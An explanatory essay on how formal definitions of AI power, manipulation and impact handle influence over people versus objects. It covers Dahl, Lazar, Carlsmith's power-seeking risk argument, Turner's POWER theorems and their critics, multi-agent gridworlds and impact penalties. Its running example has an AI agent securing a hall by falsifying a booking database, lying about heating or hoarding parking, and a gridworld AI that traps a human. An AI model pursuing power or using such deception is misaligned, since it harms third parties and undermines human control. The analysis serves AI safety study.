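# Influence over people and influence over things in definitions of AI impact

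## What is the difference between influencing a person and influencing a thing?

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a user and then chooses and carries out the steps itself. Researchers have tried to define formally how much power such an agent has, how much it changes the world, when it manipulates someone and what it may do without asking. Many of these definitions build on a mathematical model that contains only an agent and an environment, so they usually treat people as part of the environment, along with objects. Political theorists have more often treated power over people as a subject of its own. A small example shows why these two approaches are hard to reconcile.

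### Six ways to get a hall

A choir needs a venue for a concert on 12 June and gives the job to an AI agent that can send messages, spend money and use websites. The obvious venue is the town hall, but Ana has booked it that day for her chess club. The agent has six routes:

- (A) rent another hall;
- (B) alter the booking database so that the town hall shows as the choir's;
- (C) give Ana true reasons to swap dates;
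- (D) tell her, falsely, that the heating will be off;
- (E) pay her £200 to swap;
- (F) reserve all the nearby parking, so that she decides to move.

One could sort these cases by what the agent acts on. B and F then count as influence on things, since B changes a database row and F takes up parking spaces. C, D and E count as influence on a person, because in each the agent says or offers something to Ana. A looks like the clearest case of dealing with things alone.

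The six cases don't sort this cleanly. B never reaches Ana's mind, yet it is arguably the worst of the six for her, because she had a claim to the hall and the agent overrode it without giving her any say. The database row matters only because a caretaker will open the door to whoever is listed in it. F leaves the database and Ana's claim unchanged. The agent acts only on parking spaces, and it may have reserved each one legally, but the plan works only if Ana thinks about where her members will park and then decides to go elsewhere. Even A requires the owner of the other hall to agree, and some theorists of property would add that owning anything is already a form of power over other people.

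Sorting by whose decision the plan depends on gives different groups.

| Route | What the agent acts on | Whose decision it needs | Ana's claim to the town hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rent another hall | Money, a contract | The other owner's | Untouched |
| B. Alter the database | A record | Nobody's, though the caretaker relies on the record | Overridden |
| C. True reasons | Ana's beliefs | Ana's | She gives it up, knowing the facts |
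| D. False heating story | Ana's beliefs | Ana's | She gives it up on a false belief |
| E. £200 | Ana's options | Ana's | She sells it |
| F. Reserve the parking | Parking spaces | Ana's | She keeps it on paper and gives it up in practice |

C and D match in both middle columns but differ in whether the message is true. Researchers try to explain why this difference should matter when they define manipulation, but they disagree on the definition.

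### Power to and power over

Philosophers and political scientists describe part of this difference by distinguishing *power to* from *power over*. *Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes by any means. *Power over* is the ability to get another person to do what they would not otherwise do. The philosopher Seth Lazar starts from the same distinction in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), an essay on how AI systems come to exercise power in people's lives.

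The six routes are interchangeable as sources of "power to". Each gives the choir some chance of singing on 12 June, and an agent with all six open to it has more "power to" than one that can only rent. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes a related view, on which power is essentially the ability to restrict outcomes. The means don't matter on either view, so two choirs with the same chance of a concert have the same "power to", even if one gets its halls by asking and the other by editing records.

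The usual source for power over is an article from 1957 by the political scientist Robert Dahl, *The Concept of Power*. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic that would have gone straight ahead does have power over the drivers. From this Dahl builds a measure. Let *w* be something that A does and *x* a response by B. The amount of A's power over B, which he writes as *M* after the German *Macht*, is

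M = P(x, given that A does w) − P(x, given that A does not do w).

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so *M*, the change in probability, is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in 100, so *M* is 0.98. Dahl also requires that the response come after the action and that the two people have some connection.

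To use invented numbers, if Ana would give up the hall unprompted with probability 0.05, and the true reasons, the false heating story and the £200 would each raise this to 0.65, then *M* is 0.60 in all three cases. *M* measures how much the agent changes the probability that she gives up the hall, regardless of the method it uses.

Route B is harder to score because *M* depends on how the response is described. If *x* is "the chess club plays somewhere else on 12 June", altering the database makes it nearly certain, and *M* is about 0.95, well above the 0.60 for reasons, lies and cash. If *x* is "Ana agrees to give up the hall", *M* is zero, since nobody asks her. In Route A, the owner of the other hall would not have let the choir in without the agent's offer. Dahl's formula therefore counts an ordinary rental as strong power over the landlord, and a safety rule that flagged every high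 value of *M* would flag most commerce.

Dahl's measure also does not depend on what A intends. He gives the example of a father whose request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably sends the boy off swimming. This is a kind of negative power, though the father doesn't want the result. So if the choir's agent reserves the parking for the singers' own cars and never considers Ana, its power over her is the same as if it had planned the effect on her. This helps anyone studying AI systems, whose intentions are hard to establish, but it also means that *M* cannot be used to tell deliberate influence from accidental influence.

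Dahl's account includes things as resources that a person can use to affect someone else. He calls such resources the *base* of that person's power, and describes the base as "inert, passive" until somebody exploits it. The £200, the parking spaces and the database password are all resources of this kind. The account leaves out control of things for its own sake. Dahl grants that ordinary speech also applies the word "power" to relations with objects, but he sets that usage aside because relations among human beings give him enough to study. The parties he has in mind are people, groups, offices and governments, so a computer program isn't an obvious candidate for holding power.

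Lazar goes further on that last point. A program that merely applies rules somebody else wrote may be just a tool, in which case its owners hold the power. But if a system can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control, he thinks it very likely has power over that person. By this test, the choir has power over Ana if it approves every message its agent sends, but if it only tells the agent to get a hall and then leaves it unsupervised, the agent might have some power over her too.

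Lazar also distinguishes three ways of exercising power over someone: affecting how well their life goes, changing their options, and changing their beliefs and desires. In his example, Alice wants corporate secrets from Bob. If she threatens to have his arm broken, she changes his options. She also changes his options if she hacks his computer so that his emails upload themselves to her server, which is very close to route B. If she shows him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, she works on his beliefs and desires, as the agent does in route C. Breaking his arm counts as an exercise of power in its own right, even if Bob does nothing differently afterwards, a case that Dahl's formula would not cover.

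On Lazar's list, B, E and F fall under options, because the agent removes one of Ana's options, adds one, or makes one more expensive. C and D fall under beliefs. This seems better than sorting by what the agent touches, because it is based on what changes for Ana. It still groups honest persuasion with lying. Lazar can accept that, since he holds that power is everywhere and isn't necessarily bad, and he treats when it is justified as a separate question.

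He sets aside "power to", which he thinks theories of fair distribution can handle, and the power of social structures, the networks of roles, rules and expectations that shape what happens to people. He prefers to say that only agents exercise power, but concedes that structures often determine who has power over whom. That concession applies to Route B, where typing a name into a database gives someone a hall only if the council has a rule that the database decides.

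Neither Dahl nor Lazar offers a single number for how much power someone has overall. Dahl asks whether a professor who can get ten students into an exam on a Friday afternoon is more powerful than the New Haven police, who can stop about half of the students parking near his office from overstaying the limit. He thinks the question can't be answered without first deciding that the two relationships are comparable. Measuring overall power is even harder for software that deals with a great many people at once. Lazar points out that a tiny influence on each voter in an evenly divided electorate could decide the election, although it would be very little power over any one voter.

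### Why AI safety researchers might want the distinction

Much of the worry about powerful AI takes the form of an argument about power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, presents a well-known version. If a very capable AI system makes plans, understands its situation in the world, and has flawed objectives, it will have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with nearly any objective. If enough such systems do this and people fail to correct them, humanity ends up permanently disempowered. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later.

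Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, which is "power to." For a formal version, he refers to Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose quantity POWER is about how well an agent could do on average over many possible goals. But the danger his argument ends with involves "power over," since AI systems seek power over humans and humans lose theirs. The argument therefore has to move from the first kind of power to the second.

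Carlsmith's examples of useful resources mix influence over people with influence over things, which makes the crossing from one to the other easy to miss. He lists money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence in one sentence. He separates them later, when he goes through eleven mechanisms by which an AI might gain power. An AI could get computing power by hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing it, and could use it to run more copies of itself. It could get human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. Social influence is broader, and covers manipulating public debate, lobbying, and weakening the institutions that might respond.

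The mechanisms can substitute for one another. Carlsmith expects automated factories and vehicles to be easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers, so a system with enough robots would have fewer people to win over. An AI can also control things in order to affect other agents. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, in rooms with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock away the ramps, which the seekers could use to get over walls but which had no obvious use for the hiders themselves. Route F applies the same strategy to parking spaces.

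Carlsmith says he is not addressing what could be done to lower the risk, but compute and social influence differ on that question. The owner of a data centre can meter an agent's compute, cap it and switch it off, and afterwards things are more or less as they were. Nobody has a meter for social influence, and closing the agent's account leaves Ana still believing the heating will be off. To undo that, somebody must tell her the truth and offer her the hall back. A flat cap on influence would not make sense either. Rationing compute does not wrong the processors, but a ban on influencing Ana would rule out giving her true reasons, which is probably what the choir should want its agent to try first.

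The other routes need different precautions. For B, the council needs better access controls on its database. F is the hardest to guard against, because the agent has permission for every reservation and tells no lies. A person might notice the pattern and ask why a choir needs sixty parking spaces, or a spending limit might catch it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of the larger argument are too weak, because showing that power would be useful for many goals does not show that AI agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He gives the example that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. The hall case doesn't depend on who is right about this, since an agent with no goals beyond 12 June still has to choose a route.

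### Where people go in the standard model

Much of the formal work is based on the *Markov decision process*, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes. At each step, the agent is in a *state* and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

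For the choir, the starting state could be "no venue yet; Ana has the town hall" and the actions could be the six routes. If a venue is worth 10 points and renting another hall costs 3, renting straight away earns 7. With the same invented 65% chance that Ana agrees when the agent gives her reasons, true or false, the policy "write to Ana with true reasons, and rent if she refuses" earns 8.95 on average (0.65 × 10 plus 0.35 × 7). The same policy with the false heating story instead of the true reasons also earns 8.95. If altering the database always works, it earns 10, which makes it the best policy in the model.

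The designer could subtract points for B and D. But the chapter's general advice is that the reward should specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". That is sensible for chess, where the program should win the game rather than collect pieces and lose. But the choir's six routes share a goal and differ only in method. To penalize the bad ones, the designer has to describe what is wrong with them in terms of states and actions.

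In this model the environment is everything outside the agent, including Ana. Her likely answers become entries in the table of transition probabilities. If being lied to would make her less willing to help next time, the state has to include that, because each state must include everything about the past that affects the future. "Ana distrusts the choir" would then be part of the state, just as "the other hall is free" is.

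One of the chapter's examples includes people, but they are easy to overlook. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go and recharge. The mathematics represents the person who brings the can only as the average number of cans the robot gets while waiting. If the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, and this person is represented as a reward of −3. Elsewhere the chapter suggests that a designer might give such a robot negative rewards when it bumps into things "or when somebody yells at it".

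It would be unfair to read a view of human beings into this, because the chapter draws the boundary to mark the limit of the agent's absolute control, not to separate people from parking spaces. Anything the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment, including the robot's own motors. Ana belongs there too because the agent can't set her decision at will.

The limitation has been well known for decades. Littman (1994) called the standard model solipsistic in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because it can represent other agents only as parts of the environment whose behaviour never adapts. He instead used a *Markov game*, in which each agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on what all the agents do. Ana could then keep the hall, swap or complain to the council, and the model would include what she wants as well as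 what she is likely to do.

Littman tested the difference with a game of soccer on a grid of twenty squares. He trained some players with a standard method that keeps no record of the opponent's moves, and others with a method that plans for the worst the opponent could do. Both won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. He then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it. The players that planned for an opponent still won 35% and 37.5% of their games, while the others won none. Littman attributes much of this gap to the standard method always choosing the same move in a given situation, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how much a player loses by ignoring other agents. It does show that a policy can perform very well until the other side adapts, as Ana might when she hears about the heating a second time.

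In a Markov game, the modeller still has to decide who the players are. Littman also studied only games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which excludes cooperation, such as a swap that suits both Ana and the choir.

A *causal influence diagram* shows more of the route than the table of transition probabilities does. It is a graph with one kind of node for the agent's decision, another for the things the decision may affect, and a third for the agent's utility, meaning how well it does by its own goal. Arrows run from causes to effects. For route D, the chain goes from the agent's message to Ana's belief about the heating, then to her choice, to whether the hall is free, and finally to the agent's utility. For route F, it goes from the reservations to the empty parking spaces, then to Ana's choice, and from there follows the same path as route D. For route B, it goes from the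 database entry to the caretaker to the hall, without passing through Ana's choice. A reader can see which plans pass through her, but only because someone labeled one of the nodes "Ana's choice". Mathematically, that node is a variable whose probabilities depend on the nodes that point to it, and so is the node for the parking.

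## Do power-seeking theorems tell control of people from control of things?

The best-known theorems about power-seeking use the standard model, in which one agent faces an environment that contains everybody else. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that a tendency towards power can follow from the layout of the environment alone. The result addresses a dispute between researchers who expected highly intelligent agents to seek resources and power whatever their goals, and others who thought this expectation came from imagining machines with human instincts. The paper's definition of power is a version of "power to" and has no term for whether the agent works through objects or through people.

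### The POWER formula

The definition treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A person in restraints has little of it, because most goals are then out of reach. The formula turns this into a number for each state *s*:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The reward function *R* gives every state a number and represents one possible goal. *V(s)* is the most reward that an agent with that goal could collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. With γ at 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its size, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for almost all of it.

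The formula then subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over that. *E* is the average over possible goals, drawn from a probability distribution that the modeller chooses. The factor in front only changes the scale. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings that back to 1. So if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too, and it can be read as the average reward per step that the agent could expect before it knows its goal.

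Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The comparison depends only on where the actions lead, so an agent can seek POWER in this sense without aiming for power.

### More options, more POWER

Their main example is a tiny world with two rooms and an off switch. The agent starts between the rooms and can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't reverse any of these moves. The room on the right has two places, and the agent can stay in either or walk between them. The room on the left also has two places, but the agent can stay only in the lower one. If it goes to the upper one, it has to leave at the next step. Shutdown is a single, permanent state.

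Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A place in the right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The lower place on the left has a POWER of about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because an agent that prefers the upper place can be there only every other step.

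These figures depend on how the modeller draws the goals. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. The theorem therefore compares two states across many sets of goals at once. One state is richer in options than another if, after swapping the labels of some states, every way the agent could divide its future time among states when starting from the second is also possible when starting from the first. The right-hand room is richer than the left-hand room, and both are richer than shutdown.

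The theorem is that, for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function, or any distribution over them, and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions give the state with more options greater POWER as give it less. The proof uses the label swap, which turns each version where the state with fewer options has more POWER into one where it has less. The swap never turns two versions into the same one, so versions of the first kind can't outnumber versions of the second.

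In Thorstad's example, shutdown is worth 3, each place on the left 2 and each place on the right 1, so the agent shuts itself down. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a place on either side makes the agent go to that side instead. More rearrangements of the rewards move the 3 out of the shutdown state than keep it there.

A second theorem shows that, under some further conditions on the environment, the action that keeps more options open is also the best action for most reward functions. A related result, for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, covers much larger worlds, including the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. So staying alive is best for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

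The action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one, though. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

### Taking resources from others is a conjecture

In the examples so far, the agent takes nothing from anyone. It avoids ghosts in the Pac-Man result and is alone in the rooms example. Turner and colleagues extend the argument to other agents in the discussion at the end of the paper, where they conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They present this as an extrapolation from their results, and say they have no formal account yet of whether, or under what conditions, an agent that seeks POWER usually takes power away from others.

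The theorems couldn't have supplied that step, because only one agent in the model has a reward function. The model doesn't measure how well Ana could pursue her own goals, so it can't represent any loss of that ability when the choir's agent achieves its goals. A proof of the conjecture would need a second agent with its own POWER.

Turner and colleagues list other limits: trained systems are rarely optimal, and real agents usually see only part of their surroundings. They also say outright that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

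### A machine and a person with the same score

A small calculation shows what the formula counts when people are part of the environment. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, each permanent once it happens. Their rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent has a machine with one button for each outcome, and the machine always works.

Whatever the agent's goal turns out to be, it presses the button for the outcome it likes best. Its POWER is therefore the average of the highest of three random numbers. The chance that all three numbers are below *x* is *x*³, which makes that average 1 − 1/4, or 3/4. (The middle number averages 1/2 and the lowest 1/4.)

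If the machine is replaced by a person who does whatever the agent asks, the agent still gets its favourite outcome, so its POWER is again 3/4. If the person complies half the time and otherwise picks an outcome at random, the agent gets 3/4 on average when she complies and 1/2 when she doesn't, so its POWER is 5/8.

| What the agent has | POWER |
|---|---|
| No influence on the outcome | 1/2 |
| A machine that produces any outcome | 3/4 |
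| A person who does whatever it asks | 3/4 |
| A machine with one button missing | 2/3 |
| A person who refuses one outcome on principle | 2/3 |
| A machine that picks at random half the time | 5/8 |
| A person who picks at random half the time | 5/8 |
| A person who never does what it asks, and picks at random between the other two | 5/8 |

For each person in the table, there is a machine with the same score, including the contrary person in the last row, whose counterpart could be a machine with crossed wires. She is worth as much to the agent as the person who complies half the time, because the agent can ask for the outcome it likes least and get one of the two better ones. The father in Dahl's example, whose son goes swimming whenever he is told to mow the lawn, could use his son in the same way.

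The formula measures reliability. If the person complies with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random, POWER is 1/2 + *p*/4. An agent that raises *p* from 1/2 to 1 therefore raises its POWER by 1/8, whether it uses better arguments, a threat or a lie. An engineer who repairs the faulty machine raises the agent's POWER by the same amount. If a person refuses on principle to do something, the effect on POWER is the same as if a machine had no button for it.

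The theory's assumption of perfect play bears on people in particular. Turner and colleagues point out that because *V(s)* assumes perfect play, it can give odd results. Some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Similarly, some possible email may well get Ana to give up the hall at once, and the formula counts that email toward the agent's power even if the agent has no way of finding it.

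Turner and colleagues also offer a version of POWER for imperfect agents, which replaces perfect play with the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five final outcomes, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing about the environment has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find three of the outcomes has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. On this version, an agent gains POWER by learning what Ana responds to, just as it would by learning the combination of a safe.

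### Power without rivalry

The scores above depend on how the modeller draws the goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney avoids this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) by comparing the sets of results that an agent could bring about, where a result is a list of probabilities for the possible outcomes. One position confers more power than another if it allows every result the other allows and at least one more. An agent with a randomly drawn goal is then more likely to choose the position that confers more power.

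If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the larger. The sets for the reliable machine and the person who complies half the time are an example. The agent can make any outcome certain with the machine, but with the person it can raise the probability of its favourite only to 2/3 and can't push either of the others below 1/6. A fully compliant person allows exactly the same results as the machine, so the comparison again depends only on reliability.

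Tarsney also proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every case, using two positions that closely match the two awkward people. In one, the agent can rule out any one of three outcomes, as it can with the contrary person. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, as it can with a person who complies 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random. An agent that would be happy with two of the three outcomes should prefer the contrary person, who guarantees it one of them. An agent that cares about only one outcome should prefer the second person, who gives it a 3/5 chance of that outcome instead of 1/2. Nobody can say which person gives the agent more power without knowing something about its goals.

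The highest rank is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney's example is a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend could therefore get any pizza, so each has absolute power.

This is power over people, since a friend gets an unusual pizza only because the others give way, but nobody has less of it because the others have it too. Tarsney concludes that power in his sense is not inherently rivalrous. It becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, because one person can then get their way only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when a power-seeking agent would also have reason to disempower others.

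Each friend in the pizza case has absolute power because the definition considers one friend at a time and holds the others' deference fixed. They couldn't all use that power at once, since if two of them asked for different pizzas, at least one would be disappointed. Likewise, a person who defers to an AI system might keep a great deal of power under this definition as long as the AI defers in return.

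### Does POWER-seeking lead to disempowerment?

Thorstad's main complaint is that the theorems don't show that an agent would disempower people. More POWER puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever those are, and it might use that position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Showing that it would disempower people requires knowing something about its goals, which the theorems leave unspecified by design. He adds that the shutdown result may explain why an AI already bent on disempowering people would be hard to switch off, but gives no reason to expect an AI to be bent on that.

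Thorstad also doubts the way the theorem counts options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep. It can move freely inside Dreamland but never leave. If the network is big enough, entering it keeps more options open than entering either room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour Dreamland. That would make the danger easy to remove. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but thinks it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

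The same problem affects any comparison of people with things made in this way. A modeller could describe the booking database with two states, "Ana" and "choir", and describe Ana with fifty, for her different moods and opinions. If the right messages could put Ana in any of those fifty states and keep her there, talking to her would offer far more options than editing the database. Another modeller who gave Ana only two states would find no such difference.

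Thorstad's last objection is that counting shuffled goals may tell us little about how an agent will behave. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that tells us little about him, because he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. An AI trained in reasonably well-chosen environments might not easily end up with swapped values either.

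Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants more to the other side. He assumes that a superintelligent agent gets its desires at random and asks what we can still predict about its choices. He finds that an agent with only two options is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose the ones that leave less to chance. Over a series of decisions, it also leans towards choices that lead to further choices.

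It isn't clear that either bias favours getting rid of people. Gallow notes that futures without humanity might contain fewer choices, because other thinking agents tend to force more decisions. People's reactions to an attempt to eliminate them are also hard to predict, so such a plan might leave a lot to chance. A bias towards more choices can also favour danger. If a safe option ends the game, while each survived round of Russian roulette brings another decision, an agent with random desires will often choose the roulette. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger for power-seeking plans, since they are more numerous but less predictable.

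The bias against chance comes close to a preference for things over people. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. Pressing a button on the reliable machine puts all the probability on one outcome, for a score of 1. Asking the person who complies half the time gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, for a score of about 0.71. If desires follow a bell curve, an agent that can do either, and that may also care how it gets an outcome, is somewhat more likely to use the machine. But this is because the person is less predictable, and a machine that failed as often would score the same.

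Defenders of the power-seeking argument can accept much of this and add a premise about conflict. Tarsney argues that the gaps in his ranking matter less for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would be attractive under almost any goal. If people have other goals and can refuse, their ability to refuse is one obstacle to the agent gaining that power. Power-seeking could then lead to disempowerment, but this conclusion depends on a premise about people and what they want, which isn't part of any theorem. Tarsney also says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so this only partly answers Thorstad.

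A better answer to Gallow's point about lost options is that an agent can disempower people without removing them. In the three-outcome example, an agent that gets rid of the half-compliant person falls from 5/8 to 1/2, as Gallow would expect, but one that makes her fully compliant rises to 3/4. His argument may therefore be a reason to doubt that an agent would drive people extinct, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that it would seek to control them.

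### POWER in games with several players

These results concern only one agent's POWER. Two later projects defined POWER for the other parties as well, which makes it possible to ask whether one side loses POWER when the other gains it.

Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, studied games in which players act at the same time and may not know one another's goals. A player's POWER is the best expected reward the player could get while everyone else's strategy stays fixed, averaged over the goals the player might have. The main result is that in a *constant-sum game*, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The sum equals that total exactly when the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only their own strategy.

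Rock-paper-scissors shows why the sum can be larger. Let a win be worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, so the rewards always add up to 1. If both players always choose rock, each could switch to paper and win. Each then has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2 by changing strategy, and the sum is 1. The sum is larger in the first case because each player could exploit the other's mistake.

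Stavrianos takes this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and stop leaving such openings. That seems right for constant-sum games, but conflict is already an assumption in those games. The pizza friends are near the other extreme, where all players have identical rewards. For games at that extreme, Stavrianos only suspects that each player has as much POWER as possible.

Rivalry of this kind can also occur without influence over people, and vice versa. Two firms that draw lots for a fixed stock of batteries are in a constant-sum game, though neither changes the other's mind. A team member who lies to colleagues about how to finish a project they all want has influenced people, but their game need not be constant-sum.

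Stavrianos's post now opens with a warning that treating reward functions as an AI's goals is a misconception. It refers to an essay in which Turner argues that rewards shape a system during training but need not become its goals. Turner's argument weakens predictions about trained systems from any of the POWER theorems, but it makes less difference to what POWER measures.

### A human and an AI on a grid

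In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) looked for rivalry between agents whose goals weren't designed to conflict. They used *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares, where one agent represented a human and another a powerful AI.

In the experiments, the human agent first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions, in a world without a capable AI. The researchers then freeze those policies and train the AI against them, again with many reward functions. They justify the freeze by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison.

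As a result, POWER means something different for each agent. The AI's POWER is how well it could do against the human's fixed behaviour, while the human's is how well that same behaviour works once the AI is in the world. The human can't adapt, much like the frozen players in Littman's soccer game. So although the experiments give the human a POWER score, they still treat the human as a fixed part of the AI's environment, as the standard model does.

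The smallest world has nine squares. Two agents can each be on any square, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each agent has a separate reward for every joint state, so its goal can depend on the other agent's position as well as its own.

When the two agents have identical goals, they have the same POWER in all 81 states. The human's POWER is slightly higher when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are reversed (0.914). The AI is more capable and shares the human's goals, so its freedom of movement is worth more to the human than the human's own.

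When the two agents' goals are instead independent, their rewards have a correlation of zero, but the correlation between their POWER across the 81 states is about −0.5. States that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less, even though their goals are not opposed. The human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner.

This is probably the best evidence in the POWER literature that rivalry can arise without being explicitly built in, though some of the rivalry does come from how the researchers set up the rewards. The agents can pass through each other, so they affect each other only because each agent's rewards depend on both positions. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own position, the AI's position would make no difference to the human.

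Harris and simonsdsuo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open squares, or 961 joint states, and kept their goals independent. In half of the runs, they added a rule that the two agents couldn't occupy the same square, so one could block the other. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER in each case.

| How far ahead the agents plan | They can share a square | They can't share a square |
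|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the new rule reduces the rivalry, since both lose options when they are next to each other and do better apart. For far-sighted agents, it makes the rivalry worse because the AI can trap the human in a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is inside the corridor and the AI is close enough to block the way out, and the human's POWER is much lower in those states. The value of blocking appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

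POWER can register one sort of power over a person. When the AI in the corridor gains by limiting where the human can go, the human's score falls. But a locked gate would lower the score just as much, and the score also falls, though less, in the runs where the AI only moves to a busy junction and blocks nothing. The experiments measure rivalry, meaning how far states that are good for one agent are bad for the other.

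An AI can also steer someone without lowering their POWER. Suppose Ana now has the machine with three buttons, which gives her a POWER of 3/4. If an AI disconnects one button, her POWER drops to 2/3. If it instead talks her into pressing the first button, her POWER stays at 3/4, because she could still have pressed any of them. POWER averages over what she could do with every possible goal, so it doesn't depend on the choice she actually makes. Even changing what she wants wouldn't change the average.

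A lie doesn't change the result of the original formula either, because the formula assumes perfect play and so Ana has no false beliefs. In the version for imperfect agents, a lie might change the result, but only if the modeller includes her beliefs when specifying which policies she knows. The human in the gridworlds has no beliefs for the AI to change. The human's policy does respond to the AI's position, so an AI could in principle steer the human by choosing where to stand. The POWER measured for each agent doesn't show how often this happened.

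This groups the six booking routes oddly. Altering the database lowers Ana's POWER by taking the hall from her, and reserving the parking lowers it by making the hall less useful. The £200 adds an option, so it can only raise her POWER or leave it unchanged. The true reasons and the false heating story get the same score because both leave her with the hall and every choice she had before. But if the agent rents the only other available hall in town, it lowers her POWER a little, even if it has no information about her.

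## What happens when an impact penalty treats people as part of the environment?

The POWER formula measures how well an agent could pursue many possible goals. Some of the same researchers have used similar quantities to restrain an agent. An *impact penalty* is an amount that the designer subtracts from an AI's reward when the AI changes the world, or its own abilities, more than its task needs. A designer who can't write down everything people value might still be able to build an AI that leaves most things alone. People make this harder because they react to what the AI does, and the designer has to decide whether the penalty should count their reactions.

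### How an impact penalty works

An impact penalty consists of a baseline, a measure of deviation and a weight, in the breakdown given by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × d(s; b)

Here *s* is the current state of the world, and *b* is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation.

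The penalty's weight, β, has to be high enough to deter side effects but low enough to allow intended ones. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking straight through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

The simplest measure of deviation depends only on how easily the agent could get back to the baseline state. Breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred, because the agent can't undo either. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* instead looks at every state and adds up how much harder each has become to reach:

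d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

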